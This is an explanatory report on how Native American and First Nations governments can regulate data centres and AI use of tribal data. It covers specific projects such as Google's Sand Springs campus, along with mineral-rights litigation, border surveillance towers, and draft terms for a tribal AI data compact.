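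Tribes can regulate upstream activity mainly through water quality standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can treat a tribe much like a state under the Clean Water Act. Isleta Pueblo in New Mexico used this status to set strict standards for the Rio Grande, and in 1996 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's decision to apply them to Albuquerque's sewage plant, upstream of the pueblo. A data centre that released cooling water upstream could face similar limits. In Oklahoma, however, a 2005 federal law lets a tribe obtain this status only if the state agrees.

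The US Supreme Court held in a 1982 oil and gas case that tribes can tax companies on trust land. In 1989 it held that a state could tax the same production, and this double taxation makes a tribal site less attractive. A county generally can't charge property tax on a permanent building on trust land, but it might try to tax a data centre's servers, which are movable and make up much of its value.

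A tribe usually cannot zone fee land owned by non-members. In *Brendale v. Confederated Tribes and Bands of the Yakima Indian Nation* (1989), a divided Supreme Court let the tribe zone a non-member's plot in a part of the reservation that was almost entirely tribal land and closed to the public, but not a plot in an area where non-members owned about half the land. A company that buys a field in a checkerboard reservation is usually in the same position as the second plot's owner.

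Outside its reservation, a tribe mostly has only a right to be consulted, and only if a government is involved. Federal agencies must consult tribes before they fund or license a project that could damage a site of religious or cultural importance. A private data centre on private land may not need a federal licence. The Navajo Nation has no vote on how Page, Arizona, a small city beside it, uses city land. Page officials approved a land sale agreement for a possible data centre in autumn 2025, according to News From The States' *Developers eye Native nations, tribal communities for new data center projects* (2026).

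### What tribes have decided

Several tribes had taken a position by autumn 2026. Turtle Talk's August survey, *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026), includes most of these decisions.

| Tribe | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Muscogee (Creek) Nation | November 2025 | Council rejected a data centre on a ranch the tribe uses to produce food |
| Seminole Nation of Oklahoma | 7 March 2026 | Council adopted a moratorium, 24 to 0 |
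| Colusa Indian Community, California | March 2026 | Tribal energy company announced a partnership to build an AI and energy campus |
| Sault Ste. Marie Tribe, Michigan | 19 May 2026 | Backed a temporary state moratorium until there is a process for consulting tribes |
| Hoopa Valley Tribe, California | 17 July 2026 | Opened its own data centre for its broadband network |
| Cherokee Nation | August 2026 | Barred hyperscale centres on tribally owned and trust land |
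| Northern Cheyenne Tribe, Montana | 6 October 2026 | Council banned data centres on tribal land unanimously |

The Fort Peck tribes in Montana have also banned talks with developers.

Most tribes that accepted data centres have built much smaller ones than those other tribes rejected. The Forest County Potawatomi opened a $33 million data centre on trust land in Milwaukee in 2013 and rent out space and computing there. The Navajo Nation's utility runs one in Shiprock for tribal and outside customers. Hoopa's facility is the hub of the tribe's internet service. Only Colusa is planning specifically for AI on a large scale. It would be consistent for a tribe to ban hyperscale centres but build a small one to keep its health records and recordings on its own land, in line with the OCAP principle of possession.

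The bans also differ in how much they can stop. The Northern Cheyenne council tried to close loopholes by listing other names for data centres, including "server farms, cloud campuses" and cryptocurrency mines, according to Buffalo's Fire. The ban applies to tribal employees as well as companies and covers projects already under way. Almost all of the reservation is tribal or trust land, so developers have few ways to avoid the ban.

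The Cherokee Nation's principal chief set up a nine-member task force in February 2026, and the Nation announced a ban on data centres on tribal lands after the task force reported on 5 August. TechRadar's *Cherokee Nation joins list of tribes banning data centers on tribal lands* reports that the Nation cited water, energy, noise and cultural sites, and that it will not support any new data centre without early consultation. The ban does not affect the data centre that Google has run on the reservation, near Pryor, since 2011. Because most land on the reservation is privately owned, the demand for consultation is the only part of the policy meant to cover most of the reservation, and a company on private land could ignore it.

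### Revenue, electricity and water

The case for building is strongest when the tribe owns the facility, because it can then sell electricity, train staff and decide who uses the machines, rather than only collect rent. Colusa plans to expand its generating capacity to more than 100 megawatts within 18 months of the March announcement. In a column for Anadisgoi, the Cherokee principal chief wrote that data centres bring "real economic opportunity", though he was then asking for a study of the risks. The US Department of Energy's Indian energy office has promoted data centres to tribes with webinars and a fact sheet called *Beyond Land Leases*.

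Ownership also carries risk. A tribe that borrows to build power plants for one AI company could be left with the debt if the company moves out, while a landlord would lose only the rent. Once built, data centres also employ few people compared with a casino of similar cost, so a council that mainly wants jobs might do better with a different project.

Electricity is the larger burden at most sites. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, about as much as 80,000 American homes. If the local utility has to build power lines or plants for it and spreads the cost over all customers, households pay part of the bill. The Northern Cheyenne council gave this as one reason for its ban. In March 2026 the White House asked companies to promise to "build, bring, or buy" their own power. Households on a reservation cannot enforce such a pledge, but a tribe can put the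 same promise in a lease.

A data centre's water use depends on its cooling system. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which many data centres remove by evaporating water. Others recirculate their water and cool it with fans or refrigeration, which saves water but usually takes more electricity. If the 100-megawatt centre evaporated one litre for every kilowatt-hour, it would use 876 million litres a year, as much as roughly 2,100 American homes. A large river could easily supply that much, but a reservation's only aquifer might not. In arguing for the Seminole moratorium, council member Glen Chebon Kernell warned that there was "no turning back" once the tribe had used up or contaminated its water (Native News Online).

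Kernell proposed the moratorium after a start-up asked the council to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a letter of intent before discussing its project. He called an emergency town hall on 3 March, and the council voted four days later. Its resolution bars even inquiries about data centres of any size while the moratorium lasts. Developers have ordinary reasons for secrecy, since landowners raise their prices when they learn that a large technology company is buying. But a council that signs such an agreement may be unable to tell its citizens how much water the project needs, in which case consent can hardly be informed. Some state legislators have proposed banning these agreements for data centres, according to Fitzpatrick, and a tribal council could do the same for its own officials.

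### Google's project at Sand Springs

A clear example of overlapping authority is Project Spring, a proposed Google campus on about 827 acres in Osage County, Oklahoma. The Osage Nation regards the whole county as its reservation. The site is private land that the city of Sand Springs annexed in June 2025. The city council approved the rezoning in February 2026, after months of meetings and opposition (Rain, *Sand Springs city council approves rezoning for proposed Google data center*). Construction is due to start in 2027.

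The city of Sand Springs has the ordinary powers of local government, including zoning and tax incentives. The developer, White Rose Partners, said Google would be one of the largest taxpayers in the county (Tulsa Flyer, 2026). The city then considered replacing all property tax for 25 years with annual payments based on the size of each building, according to New Project Media's *Sand Springs, OK to consider tax incentives for Google data center project*. The campus could have three phases costing $1 billion each. The public benefit therefore depends on how the city sets those payments, and the plan as reported gives no share to the Osage Nation.

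**The state** controls how cities grow. A residents' group and neighbouring landowners have sued to overturn Sand Springs' annexation of a data centre site, and on 12 October 2026 Oklahoma Attorney General Gentner Drummond asked to join them. *Drummond seeks to join Sand Springs data center annexation fight* (Allen, 2026) explains that the city connected the site to its existing boundary through a narrow strip it had annexed in 1966. Drummond argues that the strip's only municipal purpose is to let the city annex more land, and that Oklahoma law forbids this. The city replies that the strip also protected it from encroachment by neighbouring towns, that the site's owners asked to be annexed, and that it is too late to challenge the 1966 annexation. It also argues that the residents have no standing to sue, which is why the state's involvement matters. The court will hear the city's motion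 to dismiss on 22 December. If the annexation is overturned, the city's rezoning of the site would probably be invalid too.

The Osage Nation's government has the weakest position. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that Congress had abolished the reservation, and the Nation is now trying to overturn that ruling. Even if it wins, Google would be a non-member on fee land, so the Nation would have to meet the test in *Montana v. United States* before it could regulate the site. Its leaders also disagree about who should speak for it. On 5 October the Osage Congress passed a bill to give itself a say in data centre discussions (Liese and Pablo, 2026, *Osage Congress votes to have say in data center discussion*). Principal Chief Joe Tillman pocket-vetoed the bill by leaving it unsigned (Liese, 2026, *Osage bills about data center operations, reopening immersion school fail*).

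**The Osage Minerals Council** has a property right to the minerals under the site. When Congress divided the Osage surface land into individual plots in 1906, it reserved all the minerals beneath for the tribe. The council's eight elected members manage them, and the income goes to the holders of shares called headrights, not to the Nation's general budget. The right does not depend on whether the reservation still exists or who owns the surface. Mining the minerals requires a lease, which also needs federal approval.

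Building a data centre can involve mineral rights because builders have to level the ground. White Rose appeared before the Osage Minerals Council on 18 February to answer questions but made no formal proposal, according to OK Energy Today's *Osage tribe reviews controversial Sand Springs data center proposal* (2026). On 22 April the Osage Minerals Council (2026) listed a "214 Lease" for Project Spring on the agenda for its closed session. The number refers to the part of the federal regulations that covers Osage minerals other than oil and gas. Turtle Talk reported that the developers were still seeking the council's support in August.

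The royalty would be small, and the council's power to refuse the lease is worth far more to it. *25 C.F.R. Part 214* sets the royalty on ordinary rock at 10% of the value of what the company markets. If the builders used a million tons worth $10 a ton, the royalty would be $1 million, a thousandth of the cost of one phase. Because the builders would use the rock on site rather than sell it, the two sides would also have to agree on its value.

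A private organisation may also be able to stop the project. In 2013 the family that then owned the ranch gave Land Legacy, a conservation group, an easement that bans buildings, roads and industry on 270 of the ranch's 835 acres. Land Legacy's director, Michael Patton, told The Frontier (*‘David against an army of Goliaths’*, 2026) that the protected land forms a ring no road can cross, and that the builders plan to blast two hills and fill the ravine between them. Patton is a party to a lawsuit over the easement, and a court may disagree with him. If he is right about the blasting, it is also why the developers need the Minerals Council.

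People who live outside Sand Springs cannot vote for the council that approved the project, and companies similarly complain that they have no vote in tribal governments. The Tulsa Flyer (2026) interviewed one couple who live in the county near the site but outside the city limits. Osage citizens elsewhere in the county cannot vote in the city either, and in May their former principal chief, Geoffrey Standing Bear, demanded proof that the project would help them. He said developers could still leave as millionaires "and leave us with nothing" (OK Energy Today's *Tribes wary of data centers* (2026)).

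### How the Osage mineral estate threatened a wind farm

The Minerals Council's threat is credible because of *United States v. Osage Wind, LLC*. From 2010 the developers of a wind farm leased the surface of about 8,400 acres in Osage County for 84 turbines, but they did not get a mineral lease. For each turbine, workers dug a large hole, poured a concrete foundation, crushed the smaller rocks they had dug up and packed them around it. The Bureau of Indian Affairs told the company, part of the Italian energy group Enel, to stop. Enel sped up construction instead, KGOU (2023) reported.

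The federal government sued in November 2014 and lost in the trial court the next year, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2017. The judges held that digging a foundation hole is not in itself mining, but that sorting and crushing the rock to support a structure is. Under the rule they applied, taking common rock counts as mining only above 5,000 cubic yards a year. A data centre would pass that limit quickly, since lowering one acre by just over three feet moves about that much.

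In December 2023 a federal judge ordered Enel to remove the turbines, at an estimated cost of $300 million. The final judgment a year later awarded little more than $300,000 in damages, but legal fees brought the total to $4.2 million, judging by the timeline in Law360's *United States of America v. Osage Wind, LLC et al*. Enel appealed, calling it illogical to treat rocks left in the ground as a continuing trespass (Owens, 2025, *Wind Farm Co. Asks 10th Circ. To Undo Osage Teardown Order*). In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma paused the removal during the appeal, on condition that Enel post a bond of about $10 million.

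The order was unusual because the judge did not let Enel pay for the rock instead. Allowing payment would have let any developer build first and buy the mineral right afterwards at a price set by a court. Under the ruling, Google's contractors could still try to avoid mining by bringing in fill from elsewhere and leaving the excavated rock unused. That would be expensive on this site, where the plan is to fill a ravine with material from the hills beside it. Few other tribes own all the minerals under an entire county, so most could not use mineral rights in this way.

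### Projects beside a reservation in New York and on treaty land in Alberta

The Tonawanda Seneca Nation in western New York has no such property right. Its reservation borders a state-backed industrial park where Stream Data Centers wants to build a data centre of about 2.2 million square feet that would draw about 500 megawatts. The Big Woods, a forest where members of the Nation hunt and gather medicines, lies between the park and the Nation's homes. Members fear noise, traffic and diesel fumes from backup generators.

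The Nation cannot zone the park or refuse a lease there, so it has gone to court over how other governments approved the development. In 2023 it sued over a federal permit for the park's wastewater pipeline through a neighbouring wildlife refuge, and in 2025 it challenged the county development agency's decision on an earlier, smaller version of the data centre. Such cases can force an agency to study a project's effects properly. They can also delay the project, which may drive away investors who are unwilling to wait. They do not give the Nation a veto, because an agency that corrects its mistakes can approve the same building again.

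In Canada, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objected in January 2025 to Wonder Valley, a data centre park that the investor Kevin O'Leary had proposed in northern Alberta. The plan was for 7.5 gigawatts of power at a cost of about C$70 billion. The site is off-reserve land in territory covered by Treaty 8 of 1899, which protects hunting, fishing and trapping. Chief Sheldon Sunshine said that nobody had consulted his nation and that the project would take water from a river the nation's members depend on.

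Sturgeon Lake has more grounds for a legal challenge under Canadian law than the Tonawanda Seneca have under American law. As in the British Columbia mining case, the provincial government must consult the nation before making a decision that could harm its rights, such as granting a water licence, though O'Leary's company has no such duty. In 2021 a British Columbia court also held that the province had broken Treaty 8 by approving so many industrial projects that the Blueberry River First Nations could no longer meaningfully exercise their rights. That ruling does not bind Alberta courts, but a First Nation could cite it to challenge the combined effect of data centres, gas plants and wells, even if each seemed tolerable alone. Alberta has no equivalent of British Columbia's Declaration Act.

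Other First Nations in Treaty 8 territory see data centres as an opportunity. The Woodland Cree First Nation, for instance, has announced plans with a partner for its own 650-megawatt data centre.

### Surveillance towers on the Tohono O'odham Nation

The Tohono O'odham Nation's reservation in Arizona runs along 62 miles of the Mexican border, which cuts through the O'odham's traditional land. In March 2019 the Nation's Legislative Council agreed to let US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) put up ten surveillance towers in two districts. CBP hired Elbit Systems of America, a subsidiary of an Israeli defence company, for the work under a contract worth about $26 million. The land remained in trust, and CBP could use and access the tower sites.

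Each tower detects people in three steps:

1. Radar sweeps the ground and picks up anything that moves.
2. Daylight and thermal cameras turn towards the movement.
3. An operator at a Border Patrol station looks at the picture, decides whether it shows a person, a vehicle or an animal, and can send agents.

The towers reportedly have a range of up to 7.5 miles. At that range each tower covers about 177 square miles, so ten could cover at most 1,770 square miles, an area equal to about 40% of the reservation. The real figure is lower because the circles overlap, hills block the view and some of the area is in Mexico. The towers cannot record only smugglers, so they also record residents herding cattle, gathering cactus fruit or visiting relatives.

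The council had reasons to agree, since smugglers crossed the reservation and the Nation strongly opposed President Trump's border wall. Verlon Jose, then the Nation's vice-chairman, described the towers as a compromise that might dissuade the government from building the wall. Opponents, many of them in the Gu-Vo district, said the towers and their roads would disturb burial and ceremonial sites. They also said Border Patrol agents already stopped and questioned members on their own land, and that the towers would make this surveillance permanent.

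The Nation was also bargaining with the government that holds legal title to its land, and it had much more to fear from refusing than a tribe turning down Google would. Federal law lets immigration officers enter private land, though not homes, without a warrant within 25 miles of the border. A refusal could have kept the towers off those sites, but it would not have kept the agents away, and Congress could have authorised the government to take the land.

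Agreeing to a tower also does not settle how its recordings may be used. Elsewhere on the border, CBP has installed newer towers that use AI to tell people from animals and vehicles without an operator. Unless the terms of access forbid it, CBP could add similar software to the feeds from older towers without using more land, or train the software on years of footage from the reservation. This would be the kind of secondary use the Havasupai objected to.

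## What an AI compact would contain and what stands in its way

A tribe that lets an agency put a surveillance tower on its land can use the same agreement to settle what happens to the footage. An AI compact would do this on a larger scale, with a state or a developer agreeing in advance how it may use a tribe's data. As of December 2026, no tribe was known to have signed one with either. Tribes buy AI software under ordinary contracts, and they have signed many agreements with states on other subjects. These give a fair idea of what an AI compact might contain.

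### Lessons from early gaming contracts

Leeds and colleagues think tribes could repeat with AI the mistakes that many made in the early years of tribal casinos. Tribes had little experience running casinos, so they hired companies such as Harrah's to do it for a share of the revenue. Suppliers controlled the systems that tracked players, and some tribes had to pay extra to see data about their own operations. Some contracts stopped tribes from hiring staff the vendor had trained. Many tribes opened casinos before they had a full gaming code, which left it unclear whose law governed disputes. Tribes in several industries later found that vendors were storing their data in other states or selling it without consent.

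Leeds and colleagues blame both early compacts and management contracts for revenue shares they call excessive, but they give no figures. Wisconsin does not fit their claim about early compacts. The Ho-Chunk Nation paid little under its first compact there and far more after renewal, when it had a business to lose. A clinic with ten years of records in one company's system is in a similar position, so a tribe should settle the renewal terms before it signs.

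In IGRA, Congress gave tribes some protection against casino managers, but no similar protections apply to AI vendors. A casino manager's fee normally cannot exceed 30% of net revenue, the contract normally cannot run for more than five years, and a federal official must approve it.

### Tax and cannabis compacts

Non-members who shop on a reservation can face the same double taxation as companies on trust land. A state cannot tax the tribe or its members there without Congress's permission, but it can usually write its tax so that the non-member customer is legally liable. *State-Tribal Tax Compacts* (Cowan, 2021) describes the usual solution, in which the tribe charges a tax equal to the state's and the two governments divide the revenue. In Washington State, a tribe with a tax compact receives all the revenue from certain business taxes and the first $500,000 of state sales and use tax,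 according to the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025). At the state's 6.5% rate, $500,000 is the tax on about $7.7 million of sales.

A tribe that promises to match the state's tax has to follow every change the legislature makes to it. Cowan also warns that there is little evidence on these compacts. Usually only the signed text survives, and researchers don't know whether long-standing compacts have benefited both sides.

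Washington's cannabis compacts are easier to study. The legislature authorised them in 2015, and the Suquamish Tribe signed the first that year. The Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Board has counted compacts with 22 of the state's 29 recognised tribes. Minnesota has since signed similar agreements, including one with the Red Lake Band in December 2025, according to the State of Minnesota's *Compacts and Cooperative Agreements*.

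The Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Board's *Cannabis Compact* (2025), a template for new agreements, sets out the main bargain. The state collects no tax on the tribe's sales, but the tribe must charge its own tax of at least the same amount, with exemptions for its members and for cannabis from its own land. The state's excise tax was 37% when the Suquamish signed, according to Harris Sliwoski's *The Suquamish Marijuana Compact*. At that rate, a non-member who buys $100 of cannabis at the tribe's shop, supplied by a state-licensed grower, pays the tribe at least $37 in tax, plus the equivalent of sales tax. Shops outside the reservation therefore don't face a cheaper rival, and the tribe can trade with state-licensed firms.

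State inspectors may check the tribe's shops, but they must give the tribal police notice and a chance to come along. The state can also ask for an independent audit of the tax records, at the tribe's expense. In return, Washington will not license an outsider's cannabis business on the tribe's land without the tribe's written consent. If the tribe doesn't answer a request within 20 days, the state must assume that it refuses.

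### Agreements on public-health data

Health agreements are closer to an AI compact because they concern data that a government already holds. Twelve tribal epidemiology centres track disease for tribes and for Native people in cities. Since 2010, federal law has directed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to give them its data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials from all 12 centres. GAO's *Tribal Epidemiology Centers* (2022) reports that seven centres had dealt with federal staff who did not recognise this duty. Seven had also faced delays, some of more than a year.

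Some centres met outright refusals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) denied one centre individual records on sexually transmitted diseases because its guidelines let it share such records only with the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to Native people. The Indian Health Service told another centre to file a public-records request for vaccination data, as any member of the public could. Three centres could get no data from at least one state in their areas.

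HHS adopted a data access policy in December 2024, and GAO now lists all five of its recommendations as implemented. CDC's *Tribal Epidemiology Center Data Access Guidance* (2026) commits the agency to answering requests within 90 days, or 15 in an emergency. The agency can still refuse a request if it gives written reasons, and it now has 15 business days to acknowledge one, up from 24 business hours under its 2022 procedures. The centres' experience suggests that a legal duty to share data achieves little without deadlines and a way to enforce them.

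Starting in 2021, Washington's health department tried to negotiate a single data agreement with all the state's tribes, but the talks ended without one (timeline in Washington State Department of Health, 2025). It then negotiated with the Tulalip Tribes alone. The two signed an agreement on 9 January 2025 after two years of work, according to Valdillez's article *First tribal data sharing agreement signed* in the tribe's newspaper.

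The agreement gives Tulalip the same access to state health data as other public health authorities. Pew Charitable Trusts' *A Historic Data Sharing Agreement Affirms Tribal Authority* (2026) explains that the department had often assumed a tribe should see only its own members' records, which are of limited use when an outbreak spreads among everyone on a reservation. Pew interviewed people involved in the talks and credits the result partly to department staff who understood tribal law. It does not report any effect on health so far.

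Other tribes can start from the Washington State Department of Health's *WA-DOH TDSA Template* (2025). Under it, the tribe and the state jointly own state-held data about the tribe, its citizens and anyone living in its jurisdiction. The department generally needs the tribe's permission before it gives such data to a third party, or publishes or analyses it in a way that identifies the tribe. But if the tribe does not reply within 30 days, the department can treat that as approval. The cannabis compacts have the opposite rule, which would be much safer for AI training because a developer cannot easily undo the training.

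The template also lets the department release tribal data in response to a public-records request, after giving the tribe ten business days' notice. A developer could therefore request records that the tribe had refused to license, unless another law kept them confidential. The Washington State House of Representatives' *HB 2685* (2026) would have exempted tribal data held by nine state agencies and by local health authorities from disclosure, but the House shelved it on 19 February without a floor vote, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 2685* (2026).

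### Terms for a hypothetical compact

Suppose a state university holds 1,000 hours of recordings of a tribe's elders, none of them online. The tribe wants software that can transcribe them. A developer wants to build it and sell transcription to schools and museums. The three might agree on these terms:

| Clause | Term |
|---|---|
| Data included | 600 hours that the tribe has reviewed and listed file by file, leaving out ceremonies, clan stories and speakers from other nations |
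| Permitted uses | Training one speech recogniser for the tribe's language, with no voice cloning and no use in general-purpose models; silence from the tribe counts as refusal of any new use |
| Trained models | The developer may keep the model only while the compact is in force; the tribe holds a working copy |
| Audit | An independent auditor, paid by the developer, inspects the training records every three months |
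| Payment | A fee at signing, a yearly fee and a share of sales |
| Disputes | A meeting within 30 days, then mediation, then binding arbitration under tribal law, with a named court to enforce the award |
| Immunity | The tribe and the university each waive immunity only for claims by another party to the compact, only in that forum, and only for orders to comply and damages up to $250,000 |
| Exit | Five-year term, or 180 days' notice; the developer returns the recordings within 30 days and certifies within 45 that it has destroyed all copies and the model |

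The clause on trained models works only if the developer can separate what a model learned from the tribe's recordings from what it learned elsewhere. The developer could leave its general speech model unchanged and store all the adjustments from the recordings in a small separate file, called an adapter. Deleting the adapter removes what the model learned from the recordings. But the tribe's copy of the adapter is useless without the general model, so the tribe also needs a permanent licence to run that model on its own computers. Otherwise the tribe would depend on one vendor, as the early casinos did.

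For the audit, the university could compute a digital fingerprint for each file, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents. The auditor would compare these codes with those of the files used in each training run. This check would be better at catching carelessness than fraud, because a dishonest developer could defeat it by converting the audio to another format or training a second model in secret.

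Arbitration under Washington's template for cannabis compacts is not binding, and the arbitrator cannot award damages. That may be enough for two governments that will always be neighbours. But a developer could profit from a breach and leave, so the arbitrator under an AI compact needs the power to award damages and order the developer to delete the model.

The university's signature may not waive its immunity, since a waiver usually requires a state statute. Ideally, the legislature would authorise the compact in advance, as Washington's did for cannabis compacts, to avoid a dispute like Wisconsin's over its governor's powers.

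### The payment clause in numbers

All the prices and sales in this example are assumed. Over five years, the developer pays the tribe:

1. $100 at signing for each of the 600 hours, or $60,000.
2. $25,000 for each year it keeps the model, or $125,000.
3. 3% of its sales of products that use the model. If it sells nothing in the first year and then $200,000, $400,000, $600,000 and $800,000, total sales are $2 million and the tribe's share is $60,000.

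The tribe receives $245,000 in all. The developer also pays the university $24,000 to digitise the tapes, at $40 an hour. The university takes no share of sales, much as IGRA limits a state to recovering its regulatory costs.

If the developer gave the software away, as OpenAI did with Whisper, the tribe would still receive $185,000, whereas a contract that promised only a share of sales would pay it nothing. The yearly fee also helps the tribe at renewal, because the developer must keep paying or delete the model, while the tribe already has its own copy.

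A share of revenue would be worth very little if the recordings went into a general-purpose model. Suppose a developer trained one on 680,000 hours of speech, the size of Whisper's training set, and 600 of those hours came from the tribe. If the developer earned $100 million and divided 1% of it among all the sources in proportion to the hours each supplied, the tribe would get about $880.

### Where the comparison with casinos fails

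This developer has some reason to sign, because it cannot get the recordings anywhere else. But AI compacts would have none of the support that IGRA gave gaming compacts. IGRA required states to negotiate, required federal approval of the result, and left room for tribes to obtain a local monopoly worth paying for.

Without a duty to negotiate, a state or developer can decline. Even in Washington, where the health department was willing to talk, the first data agreement took more than three years. The lack of federal approval is less of a problem, since Washington and its tribes signed cannabis compacts while federal law still banned the drug. Congress could later override state AI laws, but a ban on state regulation would be less likely to affect a university's terms for sharing its own recordings.

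A monopoly is harder to enforce over recordings than over casinos. A state can find an illegal casino and shut it down, but a tribe usually cannot tell whether a distant company has copied its recordings. A company that can copy them from a website has little reason to pay, so a compact is most valuable for material that nobody has published.

Shared languages weaken a tribe's position further. If one of five nations that speak the same language sells its recordings cheaply, the other four will struggle to get a better price, and refusing to sell will not keep their language out of the model.

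States can ban or permit casino games, but they have little control over what data developers outside their borders use to train AI. They matter to AI mainly because their universities, archives and health departments hold tribal data, so Washington's health agreements are a better model than casino compacts for most of what a tribe and a state could agree on about AI.

### Four routes to an agreement

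| Route | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Potentially every developer and archive in the country | Congress could reduce tribal authority as well as protect it |
| Tribal-state agreement | State agencies, universities and their contractors | Reaches only data the state holds |
| Direct contract | The developer that signs | Other developers can ignore it |
| Compact among tribes | The tribes that join | Binds no developer by itself |

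Only a federal statute could reach a developer that has never dealt with a tribe. Congress has already passed a related law, the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act of 1990, which requires federally funded museums to return human remains and sacred objects to tribes with a valid claim. Congress could similarly require federally funded archives to get a tribe's consent before releasing recordings for AI training. The tribe would not have to satisfy *Montana*, because the duty would come from federal law. But tribes that ask Congress for such a law risk getting one that, like IGRA, makes part of their authority depend on the states.

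A direct contract is the quickest route because the tribe doesn't have to wait for a legislature. It suits a tribe that holds its own recordings, because the tribe can refuse access until the developer accepts its terms. If a state university holds the recordings, the tribe also needs the state's cooperation.

Compacts among tribes would help the five nations that share a language. They could agree on a minimum price and a list of banned uses, and waive their immunity towards one another so that each could enforce the compact. Leeds and colleagues suggest that tribes could also jointly set standards that vendors must meet or lose the whole tribal market. That threat could work on a company that sells casino or clinic software, but would be unlikely to work on the maker of a popular chatbot.

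Washington's failed attempt at a single health agreement suggests that tribes would do better to share a template and sign separately. A "most favoured nation" clause would entitle each tribe to any better terms a later one obtains, making it harder for a developer to play tribes off against one another. Under the cannabis template, if Washington grants such a clause to one tribe, it must add one to another tribe's compact on request.

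### Whether a tribe should let the state in

Some tribes regard their languages, ceremonies and health records as theirs alone to govern, and would object to negotiating over them with a state at all. Governing's *The Protection That Tribal Nations’ Data Needs* argues that tribal nations should have authority over how their data is collected, interpreted, shared and used. Critics of gaming compacts made a similar complaint about "forced federalism". Washington's health template lends that complaint some support because it gives state statutes precedence over the tribe's laws wherever the two conflict in applying the agreement.

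Supporters of compacts can reply that the state already has the data, and that state law will continue to govern it if the tribe refuses to negotiate. A compact can also protect both sides' legal positions. Under Washington's template for cannabis compacts, the tribe does not concede that state law applies on its land, the state does not concede that the tribe is immune from state law, and neither gains or loses jurisdiction.

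This reply is convincing for tapes held by a state university, which the tribe could not otherwise control, but weak for an archive the tribe holds itself, because the state has little to offer there. A tribe could therefore limit the compact to a list of the state's holdings and deal directly with developers over everything else.

A compact could also shut out the tribe's own citizens. Minnesota keeps its cannabis negotiations with tribes confidential and publishes the agreements only after both governments have signed. Confidentiality may help governments negotiate taxes, but a council negotiating over recordings of people's grandparents should show the families a draft while they can still object.
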